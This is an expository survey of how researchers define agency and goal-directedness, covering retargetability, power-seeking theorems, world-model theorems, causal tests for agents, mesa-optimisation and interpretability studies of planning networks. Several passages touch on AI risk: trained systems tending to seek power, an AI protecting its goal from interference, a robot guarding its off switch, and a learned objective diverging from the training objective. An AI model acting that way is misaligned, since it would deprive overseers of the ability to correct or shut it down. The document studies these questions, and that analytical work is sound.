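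Disturbances are part of the starting board. To test whether a pattern survives a collision at step 50, we choose a context with a glider that will hit it at that step. For example, a pattern called an *eater* absorbs gliders that come towards it. It is therefore robust for "only the eater remains" in contexts that contain only such gliders.

A glider gun shows how the second definition works. Take four properties, one for each quarter of the board, such as "there is a glider in the north-east". Let C contain only boards with still patterns that don't touch the gun or block any of its four possible lines of fire. A gun that points north-east is robust for the first property. A quarter turn makes it robust for the second, and two more turns make it robust for the third and then the fourth. The gun is therefore retargetable for all four, provided that a quarter turn counts as a small change,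 since it changes dozens of cells but takes very few words to describe.

Krakovna and Kumar leave open how to measure the size of changes, contexts and properties, and the choice of measure can affect which systems count as optimising. They meant a *block*, a still square of four live cells, to correspond to the bottle cap and not count as an optimising system. But a live cell with no live neighbours dies at the next step, so a board with a block and a stray cell becomes one with only the block. Krakovna and Kumar later noted that, in this sense, every finite pattern recovers from some disturbances.

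They also suspect that robustness and retargetability work against each other. If a small change can give a system a new goal, something in its surroundings might make that change. For example, a computer built inside the Game of Life can compute a function for any input we write on its tape, but it isn't robust when a stray pattern rewrites the tape.

### Where a thermostat keeps its goal

Some small changes to a system give it a new target, while others only affect how it reaches the old one. One of Flint's readers used this difference to ask where a goal is located.

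Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 °C and turns the heater on whenever the sensor reads less than that. The room will settle at 22 if we either turn the dial to 22 or make the sensor read two degrees too low. A heater with twice the power gets the room to 20 sooner, but it still settles at about 20. The reader suggested that a goal lies at the last point in the causal chain where a change would alter the target. In the thermostat, this is where the device compares the reading with the setting.

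This test is useful for finding a goal inside a machine, but it has limits. A heater that is too weak for a cold night also changes the temperature the room reaches, so we have to set aside changes that merely make the system fail. The test also doesn't separate goals from beliefs. The thermostat responds only to the difference between the setting and the reading, so raising the setting has the same effect on the room as lowering the reading by the same amount. We would naturally call the first a new goal and the second a mistake about the temperature, but to justify that distinction we have to look at what the sensor is for.

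### Why most settings favour staying alive

Retargetability can sometimes help us predict what a system will do when we don't know its goal. Turner's earlier theorem about keeping options open applied only to optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that retargetability, a weaker condition than optimality, is enough.

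Their example is the video game Pac-Man, reduced to three endings. Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the utilities of the three endings are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest utility in two of the six possible orders, so a Pac-Man that maximises utility survives under the other four. Each order that leads to death can be turned into two that lead to survival by swapping death's utility with the cherry's or with the apple's.

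The general theorem concerns a decision-maker with adjustable settings and two sets of outcomes, A and B. Suppose every setting that makes A more likely than B can be rearranged in n ways that make B more likely than A, and that different rearrangements never lead to the same new setting. Then each setting that favours A can be matched with n settings of its own that favour B. So among all the rearrangements of any setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A.

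This is a counting argument, and it doesn't require the decision-maker to maximise anything. The table compares five ways of choosing, each with six settings. Each setting is an order of utilities, except in the fourth way, where it is a number from 1 to 6.

| How Pac-Man chooses | Settings that favour death | Settings that favour survival |
|---|---|---|
| The ending with the highest utility | 2 | 4 |
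| The ending with the lowest utility | 2 | 4 |
| One of the three endings at random | 0 | 6 |
| Death if the number is 1, otherwise survival | 1 | 5 |
| Always death | 6 | 0 |

Only the last can't be retargeted from death to survival. Turner and Tadepalli call staying alive "power-seeking" because it leaves more endings possible, and they argue that the same tendency could eventually make trained AI systems dangerous. But the theorem is a count of settings, and we can't tell from it which ones designers will choose. For example, someone who wants Pac-Man to die can pick one of the two orders that kill him.

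What the settings control also matters. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five possible first moves. If four of them were fatal, most settings that attach rewards to moves would lead to a fatal one. Most settings that attach rewards to later outcomes would favour the safe move, because a living player can reach far more outcomes. A learning algorithm must also be good enough to find those outcomes. DQN, an older algorithm, never leaves the first room whatever the rewards, so changing the rewards cannot retarget it to the other rooms. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will be more retargetable for this reason.

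Their condition isn't a definition of agency and would be a poor one. The random Pac-Man ignores its settings but still meets the condition, because no setting favours death. It fails Flint's definition, which requires a change to produce a new target, because changing the utilities doesn't affect a random choice.

### What an agent must know to accept many goals

A system that does well at a wide enough range of goals must contain information about its surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove this in *General agents contain world models* for agents that take a goal as input. They assume an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can see the current state, has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the environment's rules never change and that the agent never acts at random.

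A goal here is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. A cleaning robot's goal might be to clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to its charger. The goal might also let the robot choose to clean the rooms in the opposite order. A goal's *depth* is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ for goals up to depth n if its chance of achieving each of them is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

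Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. From the agent's choices alone, we can calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method works by offering bets. Suppose the mouse on the ice can take instructions, and we want to know how often it keeps its footing. We start it at the end of the row and tell it to make a first move left or right, then set off right from the middle square 20 times. It succeeds if it first moves left and then arrives at most r times, or if it first moves right and then arrives more than r times. After the first move, only the ice determines whether it succeeds, so that move shows which bet the mouse has taken.

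We repeat this for every r. If the mouse keeps its footing with probability 0.75, it has a 0.38 chance of arriving at most 14 times and a 0.59 chance of at most 15. A competent mouse therefore switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r reaches 15, and we estimate the probability as 15/20, or 0.75. A mouse with a failure rate of 0.1 switches at the same point, because the wrong bet at r = 14 or r = 15 would give it less than three-quarters of the best possible chance.

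Each trial takes two sub-goals, so this goal has a depth of 41, and the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.10 when δ is 0.1. At depth 401, the limit falls to 0.03. Even an agent whose chance of success is only a tenth of the best possible would give an error of at most 0.10 at that depth. Repeating this for every state and action gives us a model that can simulate the whole environment.

The result requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the next state, its policy may contain no information about the probabilities. They tested a simplified version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee any level of accuracy, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The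 error shrank as the agents learned to handle goals with more steps.

"Contain" has a weak meaning here. The theorem shows that the information is in the policy, but as Richens and colleagues make clear, it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. An enormous table with the right answer for every goal would also contain a model in this sense. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random or can't see the full state, provided that δ is below one half. Cifuentes points out that in the new proof an agent needs to reason only at the first step, when it chooses a bet, and can then wander at random until it has made enough attempts. If slow success counted for less, the result might no longer hold.

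Few real agents are equally good at everything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that for a suboptimal agent whose actions depend only on its goal and the current state, no fixed failure rate below 1 holds for goals of every depth. They therefore test an agent on goals that depend on a single transition, and infer only that it has a model of that transition. All these methods also require giving the agent one goal after another. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that have no goal input, where any model has to be in the agent's memory of what has happened so far.

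The theorem gives a reason to consider the range of goals a system can accept when defining agency. A thermostat reaches any temperature on its dial with a single rule that contains nothing about the room's size or insulation. It doesn't need a model of the room because we can't give it goals that require predicting how quickly the room will warm up. A system that could also achieve such goals would need some information about the room.

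### Fixed goals, dials and goals from within

Retargetability seems least convincing as a requirement for agency when a goal is hard to change. Suppose a robot keeps its destination in one memory cell, and we rebuild it to keep three copies and follow the majority. Changing one cell no longer redirects it. If we make a thousand copies and seal them in, hardly any small change will. The robot still drives to the same place around the same obstacles, so it would be odd to say it has become less of an agent. An AI system that protected its goal from interference would also be less retargetable, and most people would take that protection as a sign of agency.

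A defender could measure the change by the length of its description, as with the glider gun. "Replace the destination in every copy" is short however many copies there are. But "replace this gene in every cell" is also short, so this measure would make the tree nearly as retargetable as the robot. It seems better to treat retargetability as evidence of a goal than as a necessary condition for having one.

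Devices with dials create the opposite problem. Flint's definition excludes the robot whose dial selects a table of random twitches, because if we push it across the room, it keeps twitching there instead of heading anywhere in particular. But the definition includes the thermostat, which has a dial and recovers from disturbances. A pocket calculator also passes the Game of Life version if displaying the right answer to each sum counts as a different goal. Excluding these devices would mean requiring a wider range of goals or obstacles, and neither range has a natural cut-off.

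A third view is that real agents generate their own goals. One participant in an online discussion of utility maximisation proposed that an intelligent agent can represent arbitrary goal states and steer towards them. Some goals would serve built-in needs such as food, some would be steps towards meeting those needs, and others could come from orders, curiosity or play. On this view, a system is more intelligent the more kinds of goal it can reach. This describes people rather well, and it doesn't require someone else to change the agent's goal.

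Another participant asked whether a machine that only ever makes paperclips can "successfully navigate" towards a world with few paperclips. It may have all the necessary skills, but it will never use them that way. We could say that it can if we swap its goal and keep the rest, but that assumes the separation between goal and planner that the definition was supposed to establish. The proposal's author replied that a state counts as reachable if training the machine to reach it would produce a policy that does. The machine's range of goals then depends on what it could do after more training, which may be very different from what it can do now.

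Generating goals is also too weak a test of agency. If we connect a random number generator to the thermostat's dial, the device sets a new temperature every hour and brings the room to it. It then generates its own goals, but it is no more of an agent than when a person turned the dial. It can't choose a temperature for a reason, such as saving fuel for a colder night, because it has no further goal for the temperature to serve.

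## Agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had other effects

Kenton and colleagues base their definition of agency on the idea that acting for a reason means acting because of what the action will bring about. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

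This definition works even for behaviour as simple as the mouse's on the ice, where brevity did not help. To apply it, we only have to find out whether the mouse would still go right if the cheese were usually on the left.

"Policy" has a narrower meaning here than before. Kenton and colleagues mean the rule that a system follows within one episode, such as a single run on the ice, after learning from earlier episodes. If a policy covered every possible history, including a lifetime of learning, a system that learns by a fixed rule would never change its policy.

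### Adding the rules to the diagram

A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from A to B wherever A directly affects B. In the mouse's graph, one arrow goes from its choice of left or right to its position, and another goes from its position to whether it gets the cheese. We can find these arrows by *intervening*, which means setting a variable ourselves instead of leaving it to its usual causes. If we lift the mouse into the left-hand square and its chance of getting the cheese changes, there is an arrow from position to cheese.

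This graph doesn't show that the mouse goes right *because* the cheese is usually there. Kenton and colleagues therefore give each variable a *mechanism variable*, which specifies how the original variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is its policy, the mechanism for its position is the ice, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be. The result is a *mechanised causal graph*, which can also have arrows between mechanisms.

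We intervene on a mechanism by changing it for many runs in a row, so that the mouse can learn about the change and adapt. Lifting the mouse into another square just once doesn't give it that chance.

### Finding the mouse's goal by experiment

We change one mechanism at a time, let the mouse relearn, and see whether its policy changes. Let p be the probability that the mouse keeps its footing (initially 0.75) and q the probability that the cheese is on the right (initially 0.9). Going right gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If we make the floor slightly more slippery, so that p is 0.6, going right still succeeds with probability 0.58, so the mouse has no reason to change its policy. We have to change a mechanism enough to make a different policy better.

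| What we change | Best policy after relearning | Chance of cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Right | 0.70 |
| The cheese is usually on the left (q = 0.1) | Left | 0.70 |
| The floor usually reverses the mouse's moves (p = 0.25) | Left | 0.70 |
| The floor usually reverses its moves, but it gets cheese half the time wherever it is | Either | 0.50 |
| The cheese is usually on the left, but the mouse ends up in a random square whatever it chooses | Either | 0.50 |

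The mouse changes its policy when we move the cheese or reverse the floor, so we draw arrows to its policy from both mechanisms. But if its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops responding to changes in the floor. Its position therefore mattered only as a means of getting the cheese, which the procedure labels as the utility.

The mouse also stops responding to where the cheese is if its choice doesn't affect where it ends up. This shows that the mouse had been responding because of the effects its choice would have, so the procedure labels the choice as a decision. A door hinge that stiffens in cold weather fails this check. The rule for how it moves changes with the weather, but it would stiffen even if its movement had no effect on anything.

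Kenton and colleagues also apply the method to a system that recommends content. If the system aims for clicks, it might push users towards extreme views, because that makes them easier to predict. One proposed remedy was to reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user, not for actual clicks. An earlier analysis concluded that this would remove any incentive to change people's opinions. But developers usually fit such models to past clicks, so if people reacted differently to recommendations, the model would change and training would produce a different policy. The system may therefore still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

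### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies all the decisions and utilities in a system, and which of them belong to the same agent, under five assumptions:

- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent.
- After every intervention, every agent makes the best choices it can, given what the others do.
- Agents break ties in a fixed order, so the mouse doesn't switch sides for no reason when both are equally good.
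- Only decisions have mechanisms that respond for the sake of something further along the graph.
- Experimenters can make any variable depend on its causes in whatever deterministic way they like.

The theorem therefore shows that experiments can find ideal agents in a system that contains them. It doesn't show that everything the procedure identifies as an agent is one, because the fourth assumption rules out false positives. Real mice are not ideal agents, and the procedure couldn't distinguish a mouse that never learned about the change from a rock. Weaker assumptions are enough to find decisions if we accept some false positives.

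The procedure can go wrong when the first assumption fails. If a person and a robot assistant share a utility, the procedure treats them as one agent. It can also miss an agent whose choices affect its own utility only by changing how another agent behaves.

Applying the procedure to a physical system requires deciding which variables are mechanisms. Ryan Carey, who has worked with Everitt on causal models of incentives, raised this problem in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' post about the paper. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and how accurate an ant's expectations about a battle must be if it fights to save its queen. Carey doubts that such questions have objective answers, and thinks the definition mostly shows how hard it is to identify agents.

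Tom Everitt, one of the paper's co-authors, replied that a repeating situation divides naturally into ordinary variables, which are what happens in each run, and mechanisms, which are the rules behind them. Roman Leventov, another reader of Kenton and colleagues' post, objected that people can change their policy in response to a single event, without waiting for the next run. Everitt thinks the experiments are valuable mainly because someone could run them in principle, which makes claims about agency more precise even if nobody does.

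### Why inventing a utility function no longer helps

Shah's indicator function for the mouse assigns 1 to going right, because that is what the mouse does. A mouse that maximised this function would keep going right after we moved the cheese, since the function doesn't depend on the cheese. If the mouse learns to go left, it isn't maximising that function.

Kenton and colleagues require an agent's behaviour to change when its effects do, so a system doesn't qualify just because its behaviour fits a function. We could write a longer indicator function that fits the mouse's behaviour by rewarding going right while the cheese is usually on the right, going left once we move it, and so on for every possible experiment. A similar function would fit the rock's behaviour, but the rock still wouldn't grow if the pipe widened. A robot that twitches at random also fails, because it would twitch in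 the same way whatever effect its twitches had.

The definition also handles Filan's two counterexamples well. If his employer started paying people to be ill, his liver would function as before, so it is not optimising his bank balance. The Go player who has a stronger player waiting behind them would play differently if the rules changed, so they count as an agent.

Leike and Hutter's dogmatic agent may fail the test despite having a sensible objective. It expects disaster if it departs from its policy, so it may never discover that its actions have different effects.

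Mechanised graphs also help separate the objective from the optimiser, because we can change the mechanism for each independently. For example, we can move the cheese without replacing the mouse, or use a mouse that learns more slowly without moving the cheese. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest measuring a system's retargetability by which changes to the utility it adapts to.

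However, the graph doesn't show whether the mouse wants to reach the cheese or avoid it. A mouse that runs away from cheese also changes direction when we move the cheese, and stops responding when its choice has no effect. So the two mice have identical graphs, just as they get identical scores for maximum entropy goal-directedness. To tell them apart, we again need a normative assumption of the kind Mindermann and Armstrong described.

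### Counting the designer

Whether a system adapts often depends on whether we count the process that produced it as part of the system.

| System | On its own | Together with what produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Rock in a pipe | Stays the same size if the pipe widens | Adapts only if someone chose the rock to fit |
| Thermostat | Keeps switching the heater on when the room is cold, even if the heater now cools | Designers who knew about the change would reverse the switch |
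| Trained network that goes right, with its weights frozen | Keeps going right after we move the cheese | Retraining would teach it to go left |
| Lookup table for noughts and crosses | Keeps making threes after we reverse the rules | Its author could copy an expert who plays by the new rules |

Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat and the frozen network are each an agent when combined with the process that designed or trained them, but generally not by themselves. They think we should often include that process when looking for goal-directed behaviour, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it.

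Including the process that produced a system makes overattribution more likely, though. A manufacturer would make a wider cap for a wider bottle, so the bottle cap together with its manufacturer counts as an agent. Likewise, natural selection would have produced a different liver if livers had affected survival differently. These conclusions are reasonable about the whole process, but they don't imply that a cap will adapt after it leaves the factory.

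Everitt says that a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers and a reflex inherits it from evolution. He contrasts them with "proper agents", which can adapt by themselves. People are proper agents because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He thinks an ant probably isn't quite a proper agent.

MacDermott and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. A species may take many generations to grow warmer fur, whereas a person who feels cold puts on a coat. They borrow Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others, and suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts. This seems more useful than deciding once and for all whether the designer is part of the system, because the designers' ability to build a different thermostat next year doesn't help us predict what the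 current one will do tonight.

### Learning without changing the weights

A network with frozen weights may still adapt to what it observes. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys systems that use their record of past actions and results to choose better actions. These systems adapt through their *context*, the information they receive as input, where other networks would need retraining.

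Suppose we train a network to move towards cheese that it can see, and then freeze its weights. If the cheese appears on the other side, the network turns towards it. Its policy is the same, because "move towards the cheese" covers both cases. If we make the floor reverse every move, a network with no memory will keep heading away from the cheese. One with a memory of its earlier moves might detect the reversal and start choosing the opposite direction. If we treat the earlier moves as learning and the later ones as a new episode, this network has changed its policy in Kenton and colleagues' sense, although its weights are the same.

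But a system can improve with experience without responding to the effects of its actions. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen-3.5-9B repeatedly attempt programming problems and simulated science tasks, with its earlier attempts and their scores in the prompt. The model did better with this record than without it, but it improved by almost the same amount when the researchers reversed the scores, replaced them with random ones or left them out.

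In a further experiment, they gave six small or mid-range models fixed sets of five earlier attempts at programming problems. Only 14 of the 360 model-problem pairs showed an improvement that depended on the true scores. Shuffled or corrupted attempts helped about as much as real ones.

A model that was adapting to raise its scores should have done much worse when the scores were reversed. The models may have ignored misleading scores because they already knew what a working program looked like, but that wouldn't explain why corrupted attempts helped. The results are good evidence that these models weren't learning much from the consequences of their earlier attempts. Models might still do so in other settings, such as when they write down lessons from their mistakes, which Kwon and colleagues did not test.

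### Groups as agents

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) use mechanised graphs to ask when a group acts as a single agent. They define agency relative to a utility function and a form of rationality, which specifies the policies an agent with that utility function could adopt, given all the other mechanisms. A variable is an agent if its policy is always one of these. They mainly use *best-response* rationality, which permits only policies that maximise expected utility.

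They acknowledge that every variable is a best-response agent if the utility function is constant, and add that describing a variable this way leads to predictions that are never false but are uninformative. They therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its policy differs in at least two situations.

This excludes the rock but not the door hinge. The hinge moves differently in cold weather, and any way of moving maximises a constant function, so the hinge is a non-trivial agent by this definition. To exclude it, we could forbid constant functions or add Kenton and colleagues' check of whether the hinge would still respond if its movement affected nothing.

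Jørgensen and colleagues call a group a collective agent if a simpler model that treats it as one agent correctly predicts how it will respond to interventions. One example is an *actor-critic* system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. Suppose the left lever gives an average reward of 0.6 and the right lever gives 0.3. Once the critic has learned this, the actor pulls the left lever. If we swap the rewards, the critic's predictions change and the actor pulls the right lever. Neither part is trying to maximise the actual reward, but together they respond exactly as a single agent with that aim would. Kenton and colleagues had already suggested that the two-agent and one-agent descriptions were both accurate, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the one-agent description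 is valid.

They also simulated five countries, with a total of 1,000 citizens who vote on how much their country should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as an agent. When countries chose the level with the greatest total benefit to their citizens, the error was 95.0% smaller than if they had predicted no change. When countries used the median vote, it was 88.6% smaller. When a randomly selected citizen decided for each country, it was 9.3% larger, so treating the countries as agents did not help. However, the simulation assumed a particular form for the countries' utility functions, and a different form might have fitted better.

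Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if every part of it follows a fixed rule whatever the other mechanisms are, provided that the simpler model keeps all the details of what the group responds to. A heap of rocks, like a single rock, is therefore not a non-trivial agent.

A shared goal isn't enough to make a group a collective agent. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 1 point if both choose 0, 2 points if both choose 1, and nothing if they choose differently. If both are choosing 0, neither can do better by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent choosing for both would always pick 1 for each. The pair is therefore not a collective agent under best-response rationality, but it is one if each player assumes that the other will adapt to its choice.

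## Agents as systems with a goal represented inside them

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser by how it works inside. An optimiser searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective function that is "explicitly represented within the system". Most definitions of agency depend instead on what a system does, or on what it would do if something changed.

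A chess program qualifies under this definition because it works out where various moves lead, scores the resulting positions and plays the best move. A bottle cap doesn't, because it keeps water in without searching for anything. Its designer did the searching earlier. Likewise, training searches for an image classifier that makes few errors, but the classifier generally doesn't search for anything when it labels a picture.

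The lookup table for noughts and crosses also fails. It finds the row for the current position, which is a search of a kind, but then plays the move in that row without comparing any scores. The minimax player passes, although the two play identically under the usual rules. A thermostat stores its setting, but it doesn't compare scores for heating and not heating.

### Objectives inside and outside a system

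Training may produce a network that is itself an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*, from a Greek word for "below", and call the function it uses to evaluate options in its search its *mesa-objective*. The mesa-objective can differ from the *base objective*, which the training process uses to score networks.

For example, suppose we train a network to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to search for routes to doors or for routes to red things, and its behaviour in training would be the same in both cases. In a maze where the doors are blue and some other objects are red, it would go to a door if it had learned the first goal and to a red object if it had learned the second. We could predict which if we knew its mesa-objective.

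Hubinger and colleagues also define a *behavioural objective*, the objective an observer would recover from the system's behaviour by perfect inverse reinforcement learning. Arguably even a brick has one, but it may be only Shah's indicator function, which they consider "neither interesting nor useful" to know. The indicator function no longer makes the twitching robot an optimiser, because it exists only in the observer's description.

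A builder could still satisfy this definition by putting the function inside the robot. Suppose the robot stores the coin-tossed policy as a table of scores, looks up the scores for left and right, and takes the higher one. It twitches exactly as before, but it now searches through two options and maximises an explicit objective. Shah's program that picks an action whose name begins with A meets the definition in the same way. To exclude both, we could require the objective to score the predicted results of actions rather than the actions themselves. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives, but they say in a footnote that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

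### Ngo's six traits

Richard Ngo thought the definition was a promising start but had two objections. One was that it is unclear what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly.

His other objection is that the definition doesn't separate planners from *gradient descent*, the standard method of training networks. Gradient descent repeatedly makes small changes to a network's parameters to reduce its error. Hubinger and colleagues count it as an optimiser because it searches through possible parameters. But it never evaluates a sequence of actions in the world, so it has little in common with a person planning a journey.

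Ngo still wanted to look inside systems, because a system can try to achieve something without taking the best actions, and its behaviour is then a poor guide to its goal. He proposed six traits of agency, each a matter of degree.

| Trait | What it involves | A system that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and affects it | A physics model that leaves itself out |
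| Planning | Considering many sequences of actions, including long ones | A program that considers only which sub-question to answer next |
| Consequentialism | Choosing plans by the value of their outcomes | Someone who follows a rule whatever happens |
| Scale | Responding to distant and long-term effects | An agent that cares only about the next few minutes |
| Coherence | Working as a whole towards the plan it judges best | A person whose impulses defeat their intentions |
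| Flexibility | Changing the plan as circumstances change | An agent that carries on with its first plan regardless |

A calculator probably has none of these traits. A satnav is slightly consequentialist, since it sends drivers round traffic jams, and most animals are self-aware, consequentialist and coherent to some degree. The robot with the stored table of twitches lacks consequentialism, so this definition does not count it as goal-directed.

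Scale is the least obvious trait. Someone who wants a coffee could slightly raise their chance of getting one by ordering ten, but hardly anybody does. Ngo thinks this needn't be because they want to save money; they may want a coffee without wanting the highest possible probability of getting one. A coffee robot with that kind of goal might never think of guarding its off switch, even though its goal is real.

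One reader objected that the first three traits amount to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser, since a planner that compares outcomes needs something to score them with. Ngo replied that his version relies on the system representing the values of its choices, not a whole objective function, but that he wasn't sure how much of an improvement this was. He doesn't present the list as precise or complete, and it includes no rule for combining the traits, so two people could agree about every trait of a system and still disagree about whether it is an agent.

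### Must an agent be built like one?

If everything that behaved like an agent also had to be built like one, we could learn about a system's structure just by watching it. The AI researchers Scott Garrabrant and John Wentworth raised this possibility in 2019 and 2022. Alex Altair and the research group Dovetail use the term *agent structure problem* for the question of under what conditions agent-like behaviour requires agent-like structure.

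Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, takes agent-like behaviour to mean steering a wide range of environments towards particular outcomes. An agent-like structure has three parts: a model of the world, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values, used to select the preferred result. Dovetail's page *Agent* adds a boundary and channels for input and output. It allows the parts to be mixed together, as a system's world model and planning may be.

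The environments must be varied, because simple tricks can work in narrow ones. If every environment is a maze without loops, a policy that keeps to the left-hand wall always gets out. Even in varied environments, a lookup table can match any policy that does well over a fixed number of steps, by listing the action that policy takes after each sequence of observations. A system could therefore be a lookup table however well it performs in our tests.

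A limit on program size might solve this problem. If each observation is one of two symbols, a table covering 100 steps needs about 2.5 × 10³⁰ rows. A much shorter program with the same behaviour has to use some pattern in that behaviour, and Altair hopes that in demanding environments the pattern will be agent structure. The limit has to be high enough to allow at least one real agent, since no ten-line program does well at many tasks.

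Altair wants a theorem that gives a minimum score for a system's structure, where a lookup table might score 0 and an ideal agent 1. The minimum would depend on the system's length, how long it has run and how far its performance falls short of the ideal. Ideally, it would approach 1 as the system ran for longer and performed better. In 2024 Altair didn't yet have even a conjecture, because the score and most of the other quantities had no definitions.

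One might also say that somebody has to fill in the table, and that perhaps only an agent could. The agent structure would then be in the table's author, just as Everitt places a thermostat's agency in its designers.

A system may be able to perform reliably in many environments without being an agent. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* describes this as potentially good news, because such a system would not bring the dangers that agents do.

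### What researchers have proved

*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, a post from Dovetail's research fellowship, proves a small result of the kind Altair wanted. It treats policies as machines with finitely many internal states. A machine reads the history and the goal one symbol at a time, and the state it ends in determines its action. The environment keeps growing, which adds new starting positions and goals. A policy is more *robust* the faster its total success grows as the environment does.

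The proof has three steps:

1. A finite lookup table needs a default action for anything it doesn't list. As the environment grows, new tasks fall outside the table, so the table can't be more robust than a policy that always takes the default action.
2. A policy that is more robust than every such constant policy therefore isn't a lookup table. It must take at least two different actions after infinitely many inputs each.
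3. A machine with finitely many states can do this only if its diagram contains loops that lead to those actions.

So we can learn something about the inside of a system from its behaviour alone. But a thermostat has such loops too, because it heats after any history ending in "cold" and stops after any ending in "warm". As the post acknowledges, these loops are far from the structure of an agent.

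*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves stronger results about memory and world models. Like the theorem of Richens and colleagues, these results use bets, but they require only good average performance and cover agents that act at random or can't see everything.

A small example shows how such a proof works. Suppose a mouse sees a red or a green light, each half the time. After the light goes out, the mouse must go left or right. If the light was red, going left wins with probability 0.75 and going right with probability 0.25. If it was green, these probabilities are swapped. If the mouse's memory is the same after both colours, it must go left equally often after both, so it wins half the time on average. That is a third less than the best possible rate of 0.75. A mouse that falls short of the best rate by less than a third must therefore remember something about the colour,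 even if it acts partly at random.

Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must keep track of differences its tasks never test. If nothing the mouse does later depends on the colour, it can forget the colour without doing worse. The results also concern only the world model and the memory, not the planner or the values. Researchers have had to examine a system's internals to find out whether it plans.

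### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. One wrong push can make the puzzle impossible, so planning ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from 250 million moves. Its designers had not given it a model of the game or a planning program.

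The researchers first trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would step there later and from which direction. Another predicted which way a box would next leave the square. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, and together their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was improving a plan.

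A probe can detect information that a network never uses, which is one reason to share Rajcic and Søgaard's doubts about probes. Bush and colleagues therefore tried to change the plan. They designed levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and added a pattern pointing along the long route to the activations for that route's first square. They counted an intervention as successful if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with patterns from untrained probes.

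| Where they intervened | Player's route: trained probe | Player's route: untrained probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The untrained probes' results varied widely, but the trained probes did much better on average in every layer. The plans also appeared during training at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra thinking time.

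This is good evidence that the network makes plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates its plans is weaker, since it comes mainly from examples of the network abandoning a route that turns out to be blocked. Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires an explicit objective, which these experiments didn't test for. The routes lead to the targets, but we don't know whether any part of the network scores routes by whether they reach them.

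### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass. They selected 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker network didn't, because such puzzles probably require looking ahead.

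The network has separate activations for each square of the board. The researchers altered each puzzle slightly, for example by adding a piece, and ran the network on the altered position. They then copied the activations for one square into a run on the original puzzle. When they did this in one of the middle layers for the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a 50% chance into 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, which would turn 50% into about 37%.

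They also found a connection, one of about 1.5 million of its type, that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Cutting it reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could read the player's next move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

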